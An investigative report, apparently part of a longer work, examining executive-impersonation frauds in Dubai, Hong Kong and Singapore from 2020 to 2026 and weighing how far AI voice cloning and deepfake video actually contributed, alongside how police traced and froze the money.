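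The Consulate-General of Japan in Hamburg described such calls in more detail in *日系企業を狙った詐欺電話・詐欺メールに関する注意喚起* (2020), a warning to Japanese companies in Germany published on 17 February 2020, a month after the branch manager's call. The consulate reported that since May 2019, callers had been phoning Japanese companies around Europe and posing as the president or a director at head office. They mentioned a secret acquisition and asked the employee to email a lawyer. The incoming number matched head office's main line, which the consulate thought the callers had either faked or hijacked. It also suspected that they wanted the email in order to learn the format of the company's addresses, which would help them imitate those addresses later.

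The consulate adds that callers hung up when they sensed the employee had realised they were not the president or director, so some of the impersonations were evidently unconvincing. The consulate does not mention AI.

Criminals were using this script on Japanese companies' foreign offices, at least once with great success, and nobody had reported a cloned voice. This doesn't prove that the same people made the January 2020 call, or that they used the same methods, but it makes the call's success poor evidence for cloning. The remaining evidence is the manager's impression that the caller sounded like the director, and the Emirati finding, whose basis is not public. A manager who rarely spoke to the director might also have accepted a fairly rough imitation.

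### Did the police in Dubai catch them?

No published prosecution or recovery is clearly linked to the 2020 case. The closest candidate is Operation Monopoly, which Dubai Police announced on 9 November 2023. The National's *Dubai Police arrest gang accused of using AI to steal $36m* (2023) reported 43 arrests. Police also identified the gang's leader and 20 accomplices abroad, and issued international warrants for them.

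Some of the police account closely resembles the 2020 case. Arabian Business' *Dubai Police arrest 43 suspects of AI-supergang over $36m deep-fake cyberfraud scam* describes a fraudster who copied the voices of the directors of two East Asian companies, told their branches that the parent companies were confidentially making acquisitions in Dubai, and followed up with emails that resembled the companies' own. The US$36 million total is also close to the US$35 million of 2020.

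The sums probably match by coincidence. Ali's *Operation Monopoly* divides the total into about US$19 million from one company and nearly US$17 million from another, which the gang robbed while police were already investigating. In the 2020 case, a single company lost US$35 million. The US$19 million went to one account in Dubai, whereas the branch manager in the 2020 case paid into several accounts. These look like different crimes, though the same group could have committed them.

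Reports of the Dubai operation also disagree about the role of voice imitation. Ali in Gulf News and Salim in the Khaleej Times describe a gang that hacked a chief executive's email and wrote to the accounts manager, but neither mentions an imitated voice. Dubai Eye's *Dubai Police dismantle international cybercrime syndicate* includes both the hacked email and deepfakes of directors. All three rely on the same police force, so the voice may have played a smaller part than the headlines about AI suggest.

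The police gave much more detail about the money. The receiving account belonged to someone who had opened it in 2018 and had since left the country. The gang moved the money through several other accounts, withdrew it as cash, and put it in the vaults of companies that store and transport money. According to Al Khaleej's *تفاصيل عملية «مونوبول»* (2023), some members then left the country while others stayed to keep withdrawing and depositing money.

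Police seized luxury cars and expensive art. Ali writes that the police recovered the stolen money, while Al Khaleej reports only that they helped return large sums to the companies. Neither gives a figure.

### Voice messages from a supplier, 2025

The second case is better documented in that Hong Kong police explained how the criminals probably got in. A merchant wanted to buy cryptocurrency-mining machines and negotiated over WhatsApp with what seemed to be a company in mainland China. Lo reported in *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* that the merchant received what appeared to be voice messages from the company's finance manager. The merchant followed the instructions and made three transfers to a cryptocurrency wallet, worth about HK$145 million in all, in USDT, a digital currency tied to the US dollar. It was the largest loss police recorded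 in the week of 20 to 26 January 2025 and made up most of that week's total.

Police found that the company's real finance manager had opened a bogus WhatsApp page on a laptop. A longer version of Lo's report, Bangkok Post's *Hong Kongers lose B870m to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used*, quotes the police conclusion that fraudsters "are likely to have compromised the WhatsApp account" and used AI to mimic the manager's voice. If the police are right, the manager was also a victim, and the criminals probably took over a real supplier's account during a real negotiation, much as email fraudsters break into a supplier's mailbox and wait for a large invoice.

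If the criminals did control the account, their messages would have come from the contact the merchant expected, and they could have read the earlier conversation to learn what the merchant was buying and at what price. Any voice messages the manager had already sent would also have given them material for a clone. Police did not say where the voice sample came from.

The headlines omit the word "likely" and present the criminals' use of voice cloning as fact. Police had better evidence than the Emirati investigators apparently did, because voice messages stay on the recipient's phone unless someone deletes them, and the real manager was available for comparison. But the reports do not mention a laboratory test. If the manager only told police that the messages were not genuine, that would establish impersonation but not voice cloning.

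It is unclear from the published accounts whether the merchant had ever heard the manager speak. If so, a clone would explain why the voice raised no suspicion. Otherwise, almost any plausible voice from the right account would have worked, and the criminals had little need for AI. The accounts also mention no arrests or recovered money.

### How closely the cases match Interpol's warning

| | Interpol's description | 2020 case | 2025 case |
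|---|---|---|---|
| Person imitated | Chief executive or finance chief | Director of the company | Supplier's finance manager |
| What the victim heard | Live phone call | Phone call | Recorded WhatsApp messages |
| How the victim paid | Wire transfer | Bank transfers to several accounts | Three transfers of USDT |
| Who attributed the voice to AI | Interpol | Emirati authorities | Hong Kong police |
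| Published analysis of the audio | None | None | None |

The 2020 case fits Interpol's description well, except that it happened four years before the period Interpol assessed and the voice served a different purpose. Interpol describes calls that get a fraudulent request past a company's checks. In the 2020 case, the director's supposed call introduced the request, and the US lawyers do not describe any check that it defeated.

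The 2025 case was a different kind of fraud. The criminals used voice messages instead of keeping up a live conversation in someone else's voice. Nobody expects an instant reply to a voice message, so they could prepare each one, discard bad attempts, and answer questions with new recordings. They also imitated an outsider whom the merchant expected to pay, so they didn't need to invent a secret acquisition or rely on a boss's authority. Interpol left the case out of its regional timeline of major AI-driven incidents, although it falls within the period and the loss was far larger than the one narrowly avoided in Singapore.

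The branch manager could have called the director on a known number to verify the request. But the merchant might well have tried to check with the finance manager on WhatsApp, where a message could have gone straight to the criminals. An ordinary phone call to the supplier's office, on a number from before the negotiation, would have been much safer.

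## The HK$200 million fake video meeting at Arup in Hong Kong, 2024

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to criminals after a video meeting in which every other participant was fake. Interpol lists the case in its regional timeline of AI-driven incidents. Unlike the victims in 2020 and 2025, the employee both saw faces and heard voices. The case is also better documented because both the police and Arup have discussed it publicly.

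### Two weeks in January

Kong's *Everyone looked real* reports that in mid-January the employee, who worked in the finance department, received a message about a secret transaction. The message appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes it as a phishing email that invited the employee to a group video conference.

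The employee was suspicious at first. According to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, which cites a CNN report, police said the meeting removed the employee's doubts because the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues the employee recognised. The Standard reported that there were four to six other participants.

The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, then ended it in a hurry. More instructions then came by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The transfers averaged HK$13.3 million, or about US$1.7 million.

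The employee discovered the fraud when contacting the UK head office, and police received a report on 29 January. The Standard reported that this contact came a week after the transfers. That fits the date of the police report, since the message arrived in mid-January and the payments took a week. If The Standard is right, the criminals had roughly a week to move the last payment and two weeks to move the first.

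Police announced the case on 4 February without naming the company. The Financial Times identified it as Arup on 17 May, and Arup confirmed this the same day. In SCMP's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, a spokesman said Arup had notified the police in January but could not give details during the investigation.

### What police think the criminals made

Baron Chan, the acting senior superintendent who presented the case, said he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and then "used artificial intelligence to add fake voices", according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2024). In an AFP report carried by HKFP, Chan similarly said the scammers found video and audio of their targets on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices.

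In both statements, Chan attributed the sound to AI. The video may have been mostly genuine footage of the executives, perhaps with their mouths altered. But Chan also told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the employee was a deepfake, and police haven't published enough detail to show how much of the video was artificial.

The criminals had to fabricate the speech, whether or not they also altered the faces. They could find the finance chief's face on YouTube, but were unlikely to find a clip of the finance chief ordering secret transfers to accounts in Hong Kong. They therefore used a fake voice to give the order, and the familiar faces made it easier to believe.

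The evidence that software produced the voice is better than in the 2020 and 2025 cases, but incomplete. Chan presented this as his belief, and the government's reply also describes what police believed after investigating. Arup, which hired outside experts to investigate, has confirmed that the criminals used fake voices and images. Neither the police nor Arup has published an analysis of the audio or said whether a recording of the meeting survives. A human mimic could have dubbed real footage, especially since the finance chief did most of the talking and the other voices mattered less. Cloning seems more likely, because the criminals had public recordings to copy and the software was easy to get.

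### How much of the meeting was live

Press reports differ on whether the employee spoke with the deepfakes. HKFP reported that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue or interaction, and the government's reply in June also rules out interaction. But The Standard reported that the employee had to introduce themselves briefly, and RTTNews reported that the deepfakes told the employee to do so before they gave instructions.

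These accounts are compatible if the request was part of the recording. The criminals would have needed only a clip of someone asking the employee to say a few words, followed by a pause in which the fakes appeared to listen. The video would then have continued regardless of the answer. A criminal would still have had to run the meeting and end it under some pretext, but nobody would have had to hold a live conversation in the finance chief's voice.

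Police described only the group meeting as a recording. They said the supposed finance chief had also contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, emails and one-to-one video calls, but did not say whether those calls were live. If they were, the criminals were capable of more than playing a recording.

Reports also differ on which other staff were involved. Kong wrote that the scammers had fooled "employees" at the branch, and a shorter report in The Standard said that other employees were told to attend the meeting. But RTHK and HKFP both described the person who made the transfers as the only real participant. The other employees may have ignored the invitation, or they may have joined a separate meeting, since criminals can replay a recording. The safest reading is that the criminals approached several people in the office, and that one of them made the payments after a meeting in which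 everyone else was fake.

### Why a one-way meeting was enough

Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, said fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them. According to The Standard, he added that scammers typically say they are swamped and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, so the victim can't ask for clarification. The criminals' main technical weakness was that a recording can't respond to an employee, but this looked like ordinary behaviour for a busy executive in another country.

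The meeting only had to remove the suspicion that the first email had raised. The criminals could then send amounts and account numbers by instant message, and answer questions there without faking a face or a voice. The employee had reason to think the messages came from someone who had been in the meeting.

The other participants helped make the scam convincing even if they said little. Each familiar face suggested that another colleague knew about the transaction and accepted it, which would make the secrecy seem less odd. Baron Chan said people had previously assumed that these scams involved only two people, so a meeting with several colleagues probably seemed safer than a call from one. Adding silent participants also took the criminals little extra work, because a fake colleague who only listens doesn't need a convincing voice.

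A second company fell for a similar fake meeting four months later. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the finance chief at its UK head office. The employee then spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference and sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe the suspect altered public videos and played them in the meeting. Hong Kong police recorded only three deepfake fraud cases from the start of 2023 to the end of May 2024. Two were these fake meetings, and the third involved a gang that used face-swapping software to apply for loans.

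Police have since advised people to question a suspicious caller or ask them to turn their head. Either test would probably have exposed a recording at Arup. But the employee would have had to challenge the finance chief in front of several apparent colleagues, in a meeting that left almost no time to speak.

### What Arup has said

Arup says the criminals deceived its staff and did not break into its systems. Rob Greig, its chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) and said it was not a cyberattack in the purest sense. Social engineering means manipulating people into doing what a criminal wants. Greig's first concern on learning of the fraud was whether clients, staff or their data were at risk, and the company quickly established that its systems were intact.

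Greig later tried to make a live deepfake video of himself with freely available software. It took about 45 minutes, and the result "wasn't particularly convincing". The attempt supports his point that such tools take little skill to use, and the unconvincing result suggests why criminals might prefer a recording.

In Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025), the chair, Jerome Frost, wrote that the criminals had used "fake voice, signatures and images". The police accounts do not mention signatures, and Arup has not said which documents they were on. A forged signature adds nothing to a video call, so the criminals presumably also sent paperwork, as in the earlier frauds about secret acquisitions.

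Arup (2024) put the total cost of the fraud at £25.4 million. The transfers were worth about £20 million. Arup has not itemised the remaining costs of roughly £5 million, which probably include the outside investigators' fees.

Arup has repeatedly said that the fraud did not affect its financial stability. That is plausible for a company with £2.2 billion in annual revenue, but the loss was large compared with its profits. Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for the following year show that pre-tax profit in the year of the fraud was £43.9 million. Without the fraud, it would have been £69.3 million. The fraud cost slightly more than that year's after-tax profit of £24.4 million.

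The outside experts examined the incident, the company's financial controls and its records. Management then concluded that this was an isolated incident and that nobody had accessed personal or project information. "Isolated" presumably means the review found no similar frauds, which is little evidence of how well the payment controls worked. Arup has not published the findings, although Frost wrote that the fraud had prompted a thorough review of governance and processes. In its public statements, the company has not named the employee or mentioned any disciplinary action.

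### Arrests and recovered money

English-language sources up to late 2026 appear to record no arrests, charges or recovered money in the Arup fraud, and no civil claim by the company.

RTTNews reported early on that Hong Kong police had arrested six people, but police had told AFP that they had made no arrests. The six arrests probably came from another investigation. The government's reply in June 2024 still listed the case as under investigation, while reporting nine arrests in the separate loan fraud. Almost two years after the fraud, Saunders Law wrote that police had announced no arrests and that the perpetrators remained unidentified. The firm also mentions eight arrests in April 2025, but those concerned other deepfake schemes, in which criminals used lost identity cards to open bank accounts.

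Nothing in Arup's accounts suggests that it recovered much of the money either. The reported cost of the fraud was higher than the value of the transfers, and a large recovery before April 2024 would have reduced it. For the following year, Arup recorded nothing under the fraud and listed no recovery among its exceptional items or other income, though a small recovery could be included in a broader total. Building, a construction magazine, reported that Arup described the incident as "resolved" in its accounts, but in the note on the fraud Arup says only that it had completed its review.

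The delay before anyone contacted head office probably made the money harder to recover. An interviewee in Construction Briefing said money paid to such criminals has probably left the account within seconds. Even then, a company can sue the holders of the receiving accounts, as Nikkei America did in Hong Kong after its 2019 loss. Arup's money went to five Hong Kong accounts, so the banks should have records of who opened them. But if these were mule accounts, a judgment against the holders might be worth very little.

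### Was AI the decisive factor?

The best argument that AI mattered in this fraud is that the employee doubted the request when it came by email but paid after the meeting. Baron Chan also said the employee made the transfers because the people in the conference looked like the real ones. In January 2024, joining a video call with several colleagues would have seemed a sensible way to check a strange email. The criminals made that check part of the fraud, which they could hardly have done without convincing copies of real people.

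The opposing argument is that a company should expect someone to fool an employee eventually, and should limit what that employee can then do. In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, Heaton (2026) argues that a later group of frauds in the United States succeeded because the payment process let a convincing voice authorise a payment, and that the fakes did not have to be perfect. The interviewee in Construction Briefing similarly wanted companies to make it harder to send doubtful payments immediately.

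The facts at Arup give this view considerable support. The fakes couldn't answer a question, and contact with the UK head office exposed the fraud. The employee could have contacted the office before making any of the 15 transfers. Nikkei America also lost a similar amount to a telephone impostor, with no reported use of AI.

Neither the police nor Arup has confirmed that one employee could make all 15 payments alone, though critics of Arup's controls often assume so. In its reply, the government said the employee "gave authorisation" for the transfers, but not whether anyone else had to approve them. Greig said that "people were deceived" into carrying out what they thought were genuine transactions, and the forged signatures might have been meant for a second approver. Any second approver may also have received messages from the fake finance chief, in which case their approval would have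 offered little protection.

The stronger criticism is that nobody checked with the real finance chief, through a channel the criminals did not control, until all the money had gone. AI probably explains why the employee made the first payment, but the lack of an independent check better explains the 14 that followed. If the transfers were of similar size, a check after the first would have limited the loss to about HK$13 million.

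## The US$499,000 transfer in Singapore that was recovered, 2025

In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company sent just over US$499,000 from Singapore to fraudsters after a video meeting with a fake chief executive. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong stopped all of the money within two days of the payment. Arup appears to have recovered little or nothing.

Most public information about the case comes from a Singapore Police Force statement of 7 April 2025, *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam*. The sum in the title is in Singapore dollars. The police did not name the company or the finance director.

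### Three days from first message to payment

On Monday 24 March, someone posing as the company's chief financial officer contacted the finance director on WhatsApp. The impostor said the firm was restructuring its regional business, told him to join a video conference on 26 March, and asked him to contact a partner at a law firm.

A finance director usually answers to the chief financial officer, so instructions from the chief financial officer would not have seemed strange. This first impersonation probably took little skill. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies’ Senior Executives On WhatAapp* (2026) explains that fraudsters open WhatsApp accounts using an executive's name and a publicly available photo. WhatsApp messages also bypass the company's email filters, and the victim has no sender's address to check.

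The restructuring explained both the secrecy and the payment. Head office might well keep such a plan from local staff until it was ready, particularly if jobs were at risk. A restructuring can also involve unfamiliar companies and large one-off payments that would look suspicious in ordinary business.

The supposed lawyer then phoned, stressed that the project was important and confidential, and got the finance director to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Singapore's police write in their *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* that fraudsters use these agreements to dissuade victims from consulting colleagues or other senior executives.

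However, the agreement gave him no good reason to avoid the real chief financial officer, who was supposedly running the project. Calling that officer on a number already on file would probably have ended the fraud on the first day.

Posing as a lawyer also made the fraud technically easier. The finance director had probably never met the lawyer, so any confident caller could play the part without a cloned voice. The criminals could answer questions in that role for as long as they liked, and only briefly had to imitate people the director knew.

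On Tuesday, the fraudsters told him that the video conference had been moved up to that day. Police do not explain the change, but it gave him one less day to mention the meeting to anyone. He joined a Zoom call with what appeared to be the company's chief executive and other people. The chief executive's apparent presence suggested that the project had senior approval, so he no longer had to rely on one person's word on WhatsApp.

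At Arup, the fake meeting overcame an employee's doubts about an email. Singapore's police mention no such doubts in this case, and say the finance director signed the agreement before he saw any fake executive. He was told to pay both in the meeting and in later correspondence with the lawyer, so it is hard to say how much the deepfakes contributed.

On Wednesday 26 March, the finance director sent the US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore, a mule account that the fraudsters controlled. They moved more than US$494,000 of it to bank accounts in Hong Kong. Police do not say why about US$5,000 was left in the account, though it could have been a fee for whoever supplied it.

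A payment to a Singapore company probably looked more ordinary to the finance director, and perhaps to the bank, than one to a stranger abroad. *Over 1,800 People Arrested in Crack Down on Asia-Based Scam Operations* (2025), an Associated Press report in Khaosod English, omits this payment and describes the victim sending the money straight to Hong Kong.

Police have not explained how the fraudsters got the local account, but two other Singapore cases show how criminals can obtain one. The Singapore Police Force's *Company director charged for money laundering, computer misuse* (2025) alleges that a man set up a company for an unknown person who claimed to want to import goods, then gave that person his login for Singpass, Singapore's digital identity system. The person allegedly used it to open a corporate bank account, which received about €4.22 million from an overseas company in mid-2022.

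The Star's *Three teens, including a Malaysian, arrested in Singapore after duping US remitter* (2026) reports a case that moved much faster. Police suspect three teenagers of setting up shell companies and corporate accounts in March and April 2026 for a syndicate in Malaysia. One account received US$2.89 million. Staff at the receiving bank became suspicious when the account holder tried to withdraw most of the money, and police had arrested all three teenagers by 25 April.

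### A script police had already published

Singapore's police, central bank and cybersecurity agency had warned businesses about almost exactly this fraud on 12 March, 12 days before the first message. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory On Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025) described an unexpected WhatsApp message from a supposed executive, a Zoom call with senior colleagues, and a fake company lawyer who sent a non-disclosure agreement. The lawyer sent the documents to the victim's personal email address, another way to keep the fraud out of the company's systems.

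Police have not said whether the finance director had seen the warning. Some of its advice, such as looking and listening for signs of AI manipulation, would have been hard to follow because people do this poorly. The advice to confirm payment instructions through an established channel was much more useful.

The agencies wrote that fraudsters "allegedly" used AI, and said they believed the fraudsters had altered their own appearance to look like executives during live calls. That method would let them answer questions, which they could not do with a recording like the one Hong Kong police believe the Arup employee watched.

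Police have not said which method the fraudsters used in the finance director's meeting. They state that the fraudsters used "deepfake technology" to impersonate the chief executive and others, but do not mention the voices or place the fake chief financial officer in the meeting. Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* says the fraudsters used a deepfake of that officer too, which goes further than the police statement it draws on.

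The police also do not mention a recording or a forensic test. They had firmer evidence in a later case, a fraud of at least S$4.9 million that involved a fake Zoom meeting with Singapore's prime minister. The Online Citizen's *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (2026) reports that investigators obtained footage of that meeting.

Without such evidence in the finance director's case, the voice could have been that of a human mimic with an altered face. An AI-generated voice is still a reasonable guess, because a finance director would probably know how the chief executive sounded.

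### The demand that gave them away

On Thursday 27 March, the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, nearly three times the first payment. The finance director realised something was wrong and quickly alerted HSBC. Police do not say why he doubted this request but not the first. The larger sum may have made him suspicious, or he may have expected the project to need only one payment.

This was lucky, because if the fraudsters had politely thanked the finance director and promised an update the following week, he would have had little reason to ask questions. He had also signed an agreement that discouraged him from asking. According to the March advisory, victims usually discovered the fraud when they checked with the real executives or when the scammers stopped replying.

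Still, the second demand may have been a reasonable risk, since a victim who has paid once may keep paying. The Arup employee made 15 transfers before contacting head office. Police put losses from at least ten cases of executives impersonated on WhatsApp between January 2025 and February 2026 at S$13.5 million or more, an average of about S$1.35 million. The finance director's first payment of S$670,000 was about half that average, and the second would have brought the total to about S$2.55 million.

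A rough calculation shows how likely the finance director had to be to pay again for the demand to make sense. Suppose the fraudsters would keep both payments if he agreed and lose the first if he refused:

- Keep the first payment and stop: US$499,000
- Ask for more: chance of success × US$1,899,000
- Break-even chance: 499,000 ÷ 1,899,000, or about 26%

On these assumptions, the second demand was worthwhile if the fraudsters thought the finance director was more than about 26% likely to pay. But they could have avoided most of the risk by waiting until the first payment was out of reach. His money was still in bank accounts, whereas about half of the US$36 million taken from another Singapore company in an April 2026 fraud had been converted into stablecoins, digital currencies tied to an ordinary currency, according to the Hong Kong government.

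It is unclear why the fraudsters had not moved the money further. They may have expected him to pay again or had trouble getting money out of the Hong Kong accounts. Police do not say when the transfer reached Hong Kong, so the fraudsters may have had only hours to move it on.

### How police stopped the money

The finance director called HSBC first, and the bank immediately notified the Singapore police's Anti-Scam Centre. This saved time because HSBC already had the details of the payment and the receiving account. With that information, the centre quickly traced the money to Hong Kong and asked its counterpart in the Hong Kong police, the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre, for help.

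On Friday 28 March, the Hong Kong centre withheld everything that had reached the accounts there. Singapore's police seized the roughly US$5,000 left in the local mule account. Together, the two amounts equal the whole payment.

The finance director discovered the fraud the day after he paid, and police had stopped the money by the day after that. The criminals who defrauded Arup probably had much longer to move the money.

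The two police centres could contact each other directly because both belonged to FRONTIER+, a network of anti-scam units founded in October 2024. In the Singapore Police Force's *Operation FRONTIER+* (2025), Aileen Yap, an assistant director of Singapore's anti-scam command, says the network has made information sharing more efficient and procedures faster than through conventional channels. That is plausible, but Singapore and Hong Kong might also have frozen the money quickly without the network. The fraudsters' choice of Hong Kong certainly helped, since police there had a specialised centre ready to act.

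A later case also suggests that early discovery matters. In a case reported by the Singapore Police Force (2026), a company's staff paid a fraudulent account on 29 April 2026 after an email from a fake supplier. Here too, staff learned of the fraud within a day from someone outside the company, in this case the real supplier, which told them it had not changed its bank account. Singapore's police worked with HSBC and with police in Dubai and Oman, and recovered all the money.

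Police publicise their successes, and full recovery is far from typical. According to the annual brief, Singapore's police recovered S$140.5 million in 2025, equal to about 15% of the S$913.1 million lost to scams of all kinds. Excluding cryptocurrency from both figures raises the share only to about 16%. Most of these cases involved much smaller sums, and the brief doesn't show how recovery varied with the time victims took to report.

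### What "recovered" means

Singapore's police wrote "recover" in the title of their statement, but said in the text that they had "withheld" and "seized" the money. According to a footnote in the annual brief, police count money as recovered if they freeze it before scammers can move it on and make it untraceable, and the figure "does not refer to monies returned to scam victims".

At a press conference in June 2025, Yap again said that cross-border cooperation had recovered the money, according to the Associated Press report. Newsgd's *Over 1,800 arrested in cross-border anti-scam operation* relayed a Hong Kong news report that the authorities had intercepted the entire amount. Neither account says the company had received the money, and there appears to be no later public report on whether it did. Because police have not named the company, outsiders cannot check its accounts for a repayment.

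No arrests have been reported in the case. Readers of the June coverage could think otherwise, because both outlets mentioned the case in stories about an operation with more than 1,800 arrests. That operation ran from 28 April to 28 May and covered 9,268 cases, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *Seven Countries and Regions Collaborate in Cross-Border Anti-Fraud Initiative* (2025). The finance director had paid a month before it began, and police have not linked any of the arrests to his case.

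In April 2025, Singapore's police said they were still investigating. The local mule account gave them an obvious lead, since someone had to register the company and open the account. Charges over the account used in March 2025 could still follow, because such cases can take years. Police charged the director in the €4.22 million case in July 2025, and CNA's *Japanese firm transferred S$6 million in email impersonation scam* (2026) reported a jail sentence in July 2026, four years after the money arrived.

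## Three large losses in Hong Kong and Singapore in 2026

Between January and May 2026, police in Hong Kong and Singapore announced three much larger losses. Criminals took HK$134 million (about US$17 million) by posing as a chief executive, US$36.3 million by posing as a company chairman, and at least S$4.9 million by posing as Singapore's prime minister. Police attributed only the prime minister case to AI. The chairman case is the most relevant because it began with a live call and is the closest to what Interpol described.

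### A Spanish branch and a Hong Kong account

Hong Kong police disclosed the first case when they announced the results of a 12–26 January operation against fraud and money laundering. The Standard's *Police arrest 71 in anti scam operation as losses top 214m* identifies the victim as a multinational that trades in used cars. In March 2025, someone posing as its chief executive in the UK told a managing director at the Spanish branch to send €15 million to a Hong Kong bank account for a confidential acquisition. The director sent the money and discovered the fraud only after contacting the real chief executive to confirm the transaction.

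The loss therefore counts as a 2026 Hong Kong case only because the money went to Hong Kong and police announced the loss that year. Ma, in *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts*, describes the victim as a senior director at a multinational company, and readers of a Hong Kong crime story could easily assume that the director was in the city.

The Standard does not say whether the impostor phoned, emailed or sent messages, and does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the fraud involved a voice at all. Impostors told the same story of a secret acquisition to Nikkei America and other Japanese companies by phone in 2019, but criminals can tell it just as well by email.

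The €15 million apparently left in one transfer, so the used-car company, unlike Arup, would have needed to check before it paid anything.

Police arrested 71 people, 46 men and 25 women aged 14 to 65. Ma writes that they included students, homemakers, construction workers and security guards. Police suspect them of holding "stooge" accounts, the local term for mule accounts, and do not accuse them of posing as chief executives. The arrests cover 69 cases with 182 victims. The used-car company's loss made up about 63% of the HK$214 million total, but police have not said how much of the €15 million they recovered or how many of the 71 suspects were connected to that case.

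The same Hong Kong police unit announced another 71 arrests in April, from a separate operation that is easy to confuse with this one. RTHK (2026) reported that the largest loss in that operation was more than HK$14 million, from an American company whose manager had followed an emailed instruction that appeared to come from the chief executive. The manager later contacted the chief executive and learned that someone had hacked the executive's email. The method police described did not involve voice.

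### A call from the chairman

On 9 April 2026, the chief executive of a company in Singapore received a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters. The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026), published on 20 May, reports that the caller told the chief executive to take responsibility for an acquisition project. The chief executive then directed the chief financial officer to arrange the funding. Between 13 and 17 April, the company sent US$36.3 million from its accounts in Singapore and abroad to two accounts at OCBC, a Singapore bank. On 17 April, the chief executive checked the acquisition with the real chairman, who knew nothing about it.

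In this case, the criminals deceived the chief executive, who then gave the chief financial officer a genuine instruction to carry out their order. Criminals usually imitate a chief executive to deceive someone in finance.

The usual advice would not have stopped this fraud. If the chief financial officer had called the chief executive back on a number already on file, the chief executive would have honestly confirmed the payment. A deepfake detector on the chief financial officer's phone would have had nothing to detect. To stop the fraud, someone had to trace the request back to the chairman or ask for proof that there was a business to buy.

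The first payment came four days after the call, so the criminals were not relying on panic. They had made the acquisition the chief executive's own project, which probably worked better than urgency. Someone who has just received a large responsibility from the chairman wants to start, and may not want to call back to check that it is real. Police do not mention any further calls, documents or fake lawyers, although the criminals must at least have supplied the account numbers.

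### Was the chairman's voice synthetic?

Police do not say that the voice was cloned. They write that a scammer was "masquerading as the Chairman", which would fit a voice clone, a human mimic, or a stranger the chief executive had no particular reason to doubt. They mention no recording and do not say whether the call had video.

The investigators' silence about whether the chairman's voice was cloned is slight evidence that it wasn't. The Singapore Police Force attributed the smaller fraud of March 2025 to "digital manipulation", and on 14 May 2026, six days before it announced the chairman case, it said deepfake technology was used to fake the meeting with the prime minister. If investigators had suspected the same of the chairman's voice, they would probably have said so, since these announcements are partly meant to warn other companies. But the case takes up only a few paragraphs in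 a statement about a ten-jurisdiction operation, and investigators may not know whether the voice was cloned, because a WhatsApp call normally leaves no audio behind.

Hong Kong's police offer another explanation for why the chief executive trusted the caller. The Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong Police conducts cross-border anti-scam operation with nine countries and regions*, issued the same day, describes a "messaging application account takeover scam" that cost a Singaporean company US$36 million in April. This is almost certainly the same case, because the month, the amount and the transfer of money to Hong Kong all match. If the description is accurate, the criminals called from the chairman's own account. The chief executive would have seen a familiar contact, perhaps with years of real messages, so even a mediocre imitation might have been enough.

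Account takeovers are common in Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports 391 cases in six months in which scammers used a compromised WhatsApp account to approach the owner's contacts. The scammers usually claimed to need an emergency loan or to have a problem with a bank transfer. A story about a US$36 million acquisition is far more ambitious, but the scam would also start with an account takeover.

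A takeover would make a voice clone less necessary, but also easier to produce because any voice messages in the account would supply samples. It isn't certain that there was a takeover. Singapore's police do not mention one, and their wording would fit a new account with the chairman's name and photograph equally well.

Police have not said how well the chief executive knew the chairman, which would help to settle whether the caller used a voice clone. A chief executive who spoke to the chairman every week would be hard to fool without a good clone or a good mimic, but one who met the chairman twice a year might accept any confident person of roughly the right age and accent.

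The published evidence does not show that the voice the chief executive accepted was synthetic. The case supports the less novel part of Interpol's claim, that a live call in a senior officer's name can lead a company to send tens of millions of dollars, but adds little to the part about deepfakes. The call also started the fraud, as in the 2020 case, whereas Interpol describes calls that get past "traditional verification protocols". Police describe no check by anyone at the company before the successful one on 17 April.

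### Where the US$36.3 million went

The criminals had wired most of the money out of Singapore by the time the company reported the fraud. Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre seized the rest and asked its Hong Kong counterpart for help.

| | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Sent to the two OCBC accounts | 36.3 |
| Seized in those accounts | 9.7 |
| Already wired to Hong Kong | about 26.5 |
| Seized in Hong Kong | more than 11.1 |
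| Not seized by 20 May | about 15.5 |

Police in the two cities stopped about 57% of the money, and Hong Kong stopped about 42% of what had reached it. That is a good result compared with Singapore's overall recoveries in the first half of 2026, when police there recovered S$97.7 million, equal to about 24% of the S$410.6 million that victims lost to all scams. These percentages include money that police froze.

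The outcome is still much worse than in March 2025, when the finance director raised the alarm within a day and police intercepted all the money. In this case, the payments were spread over five days, so the criminals may have had up to four days to move the first of them. They also had time to convert about half of the total into stablecoins. Some of that was still recoverable, as the Hong Kong seizures included money in cryptocurrency wallets.

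Singapore's police say that US$27.1 million came from a subsidiary in Luxembourg and US$9.7 million from the company in Singapore. These amounts add up to US$36.8 million, not the reported US$36.3 million, so one of the figures is presumably wrong. Police also seized exactly US$9.7 million locally. The match could be a copying error, or the Singapore company may have paid last, so that its money was still in the account when the fraud was discovered. In that case, the Luxembourg subsidiary would have borne the entire unrecovered loss.

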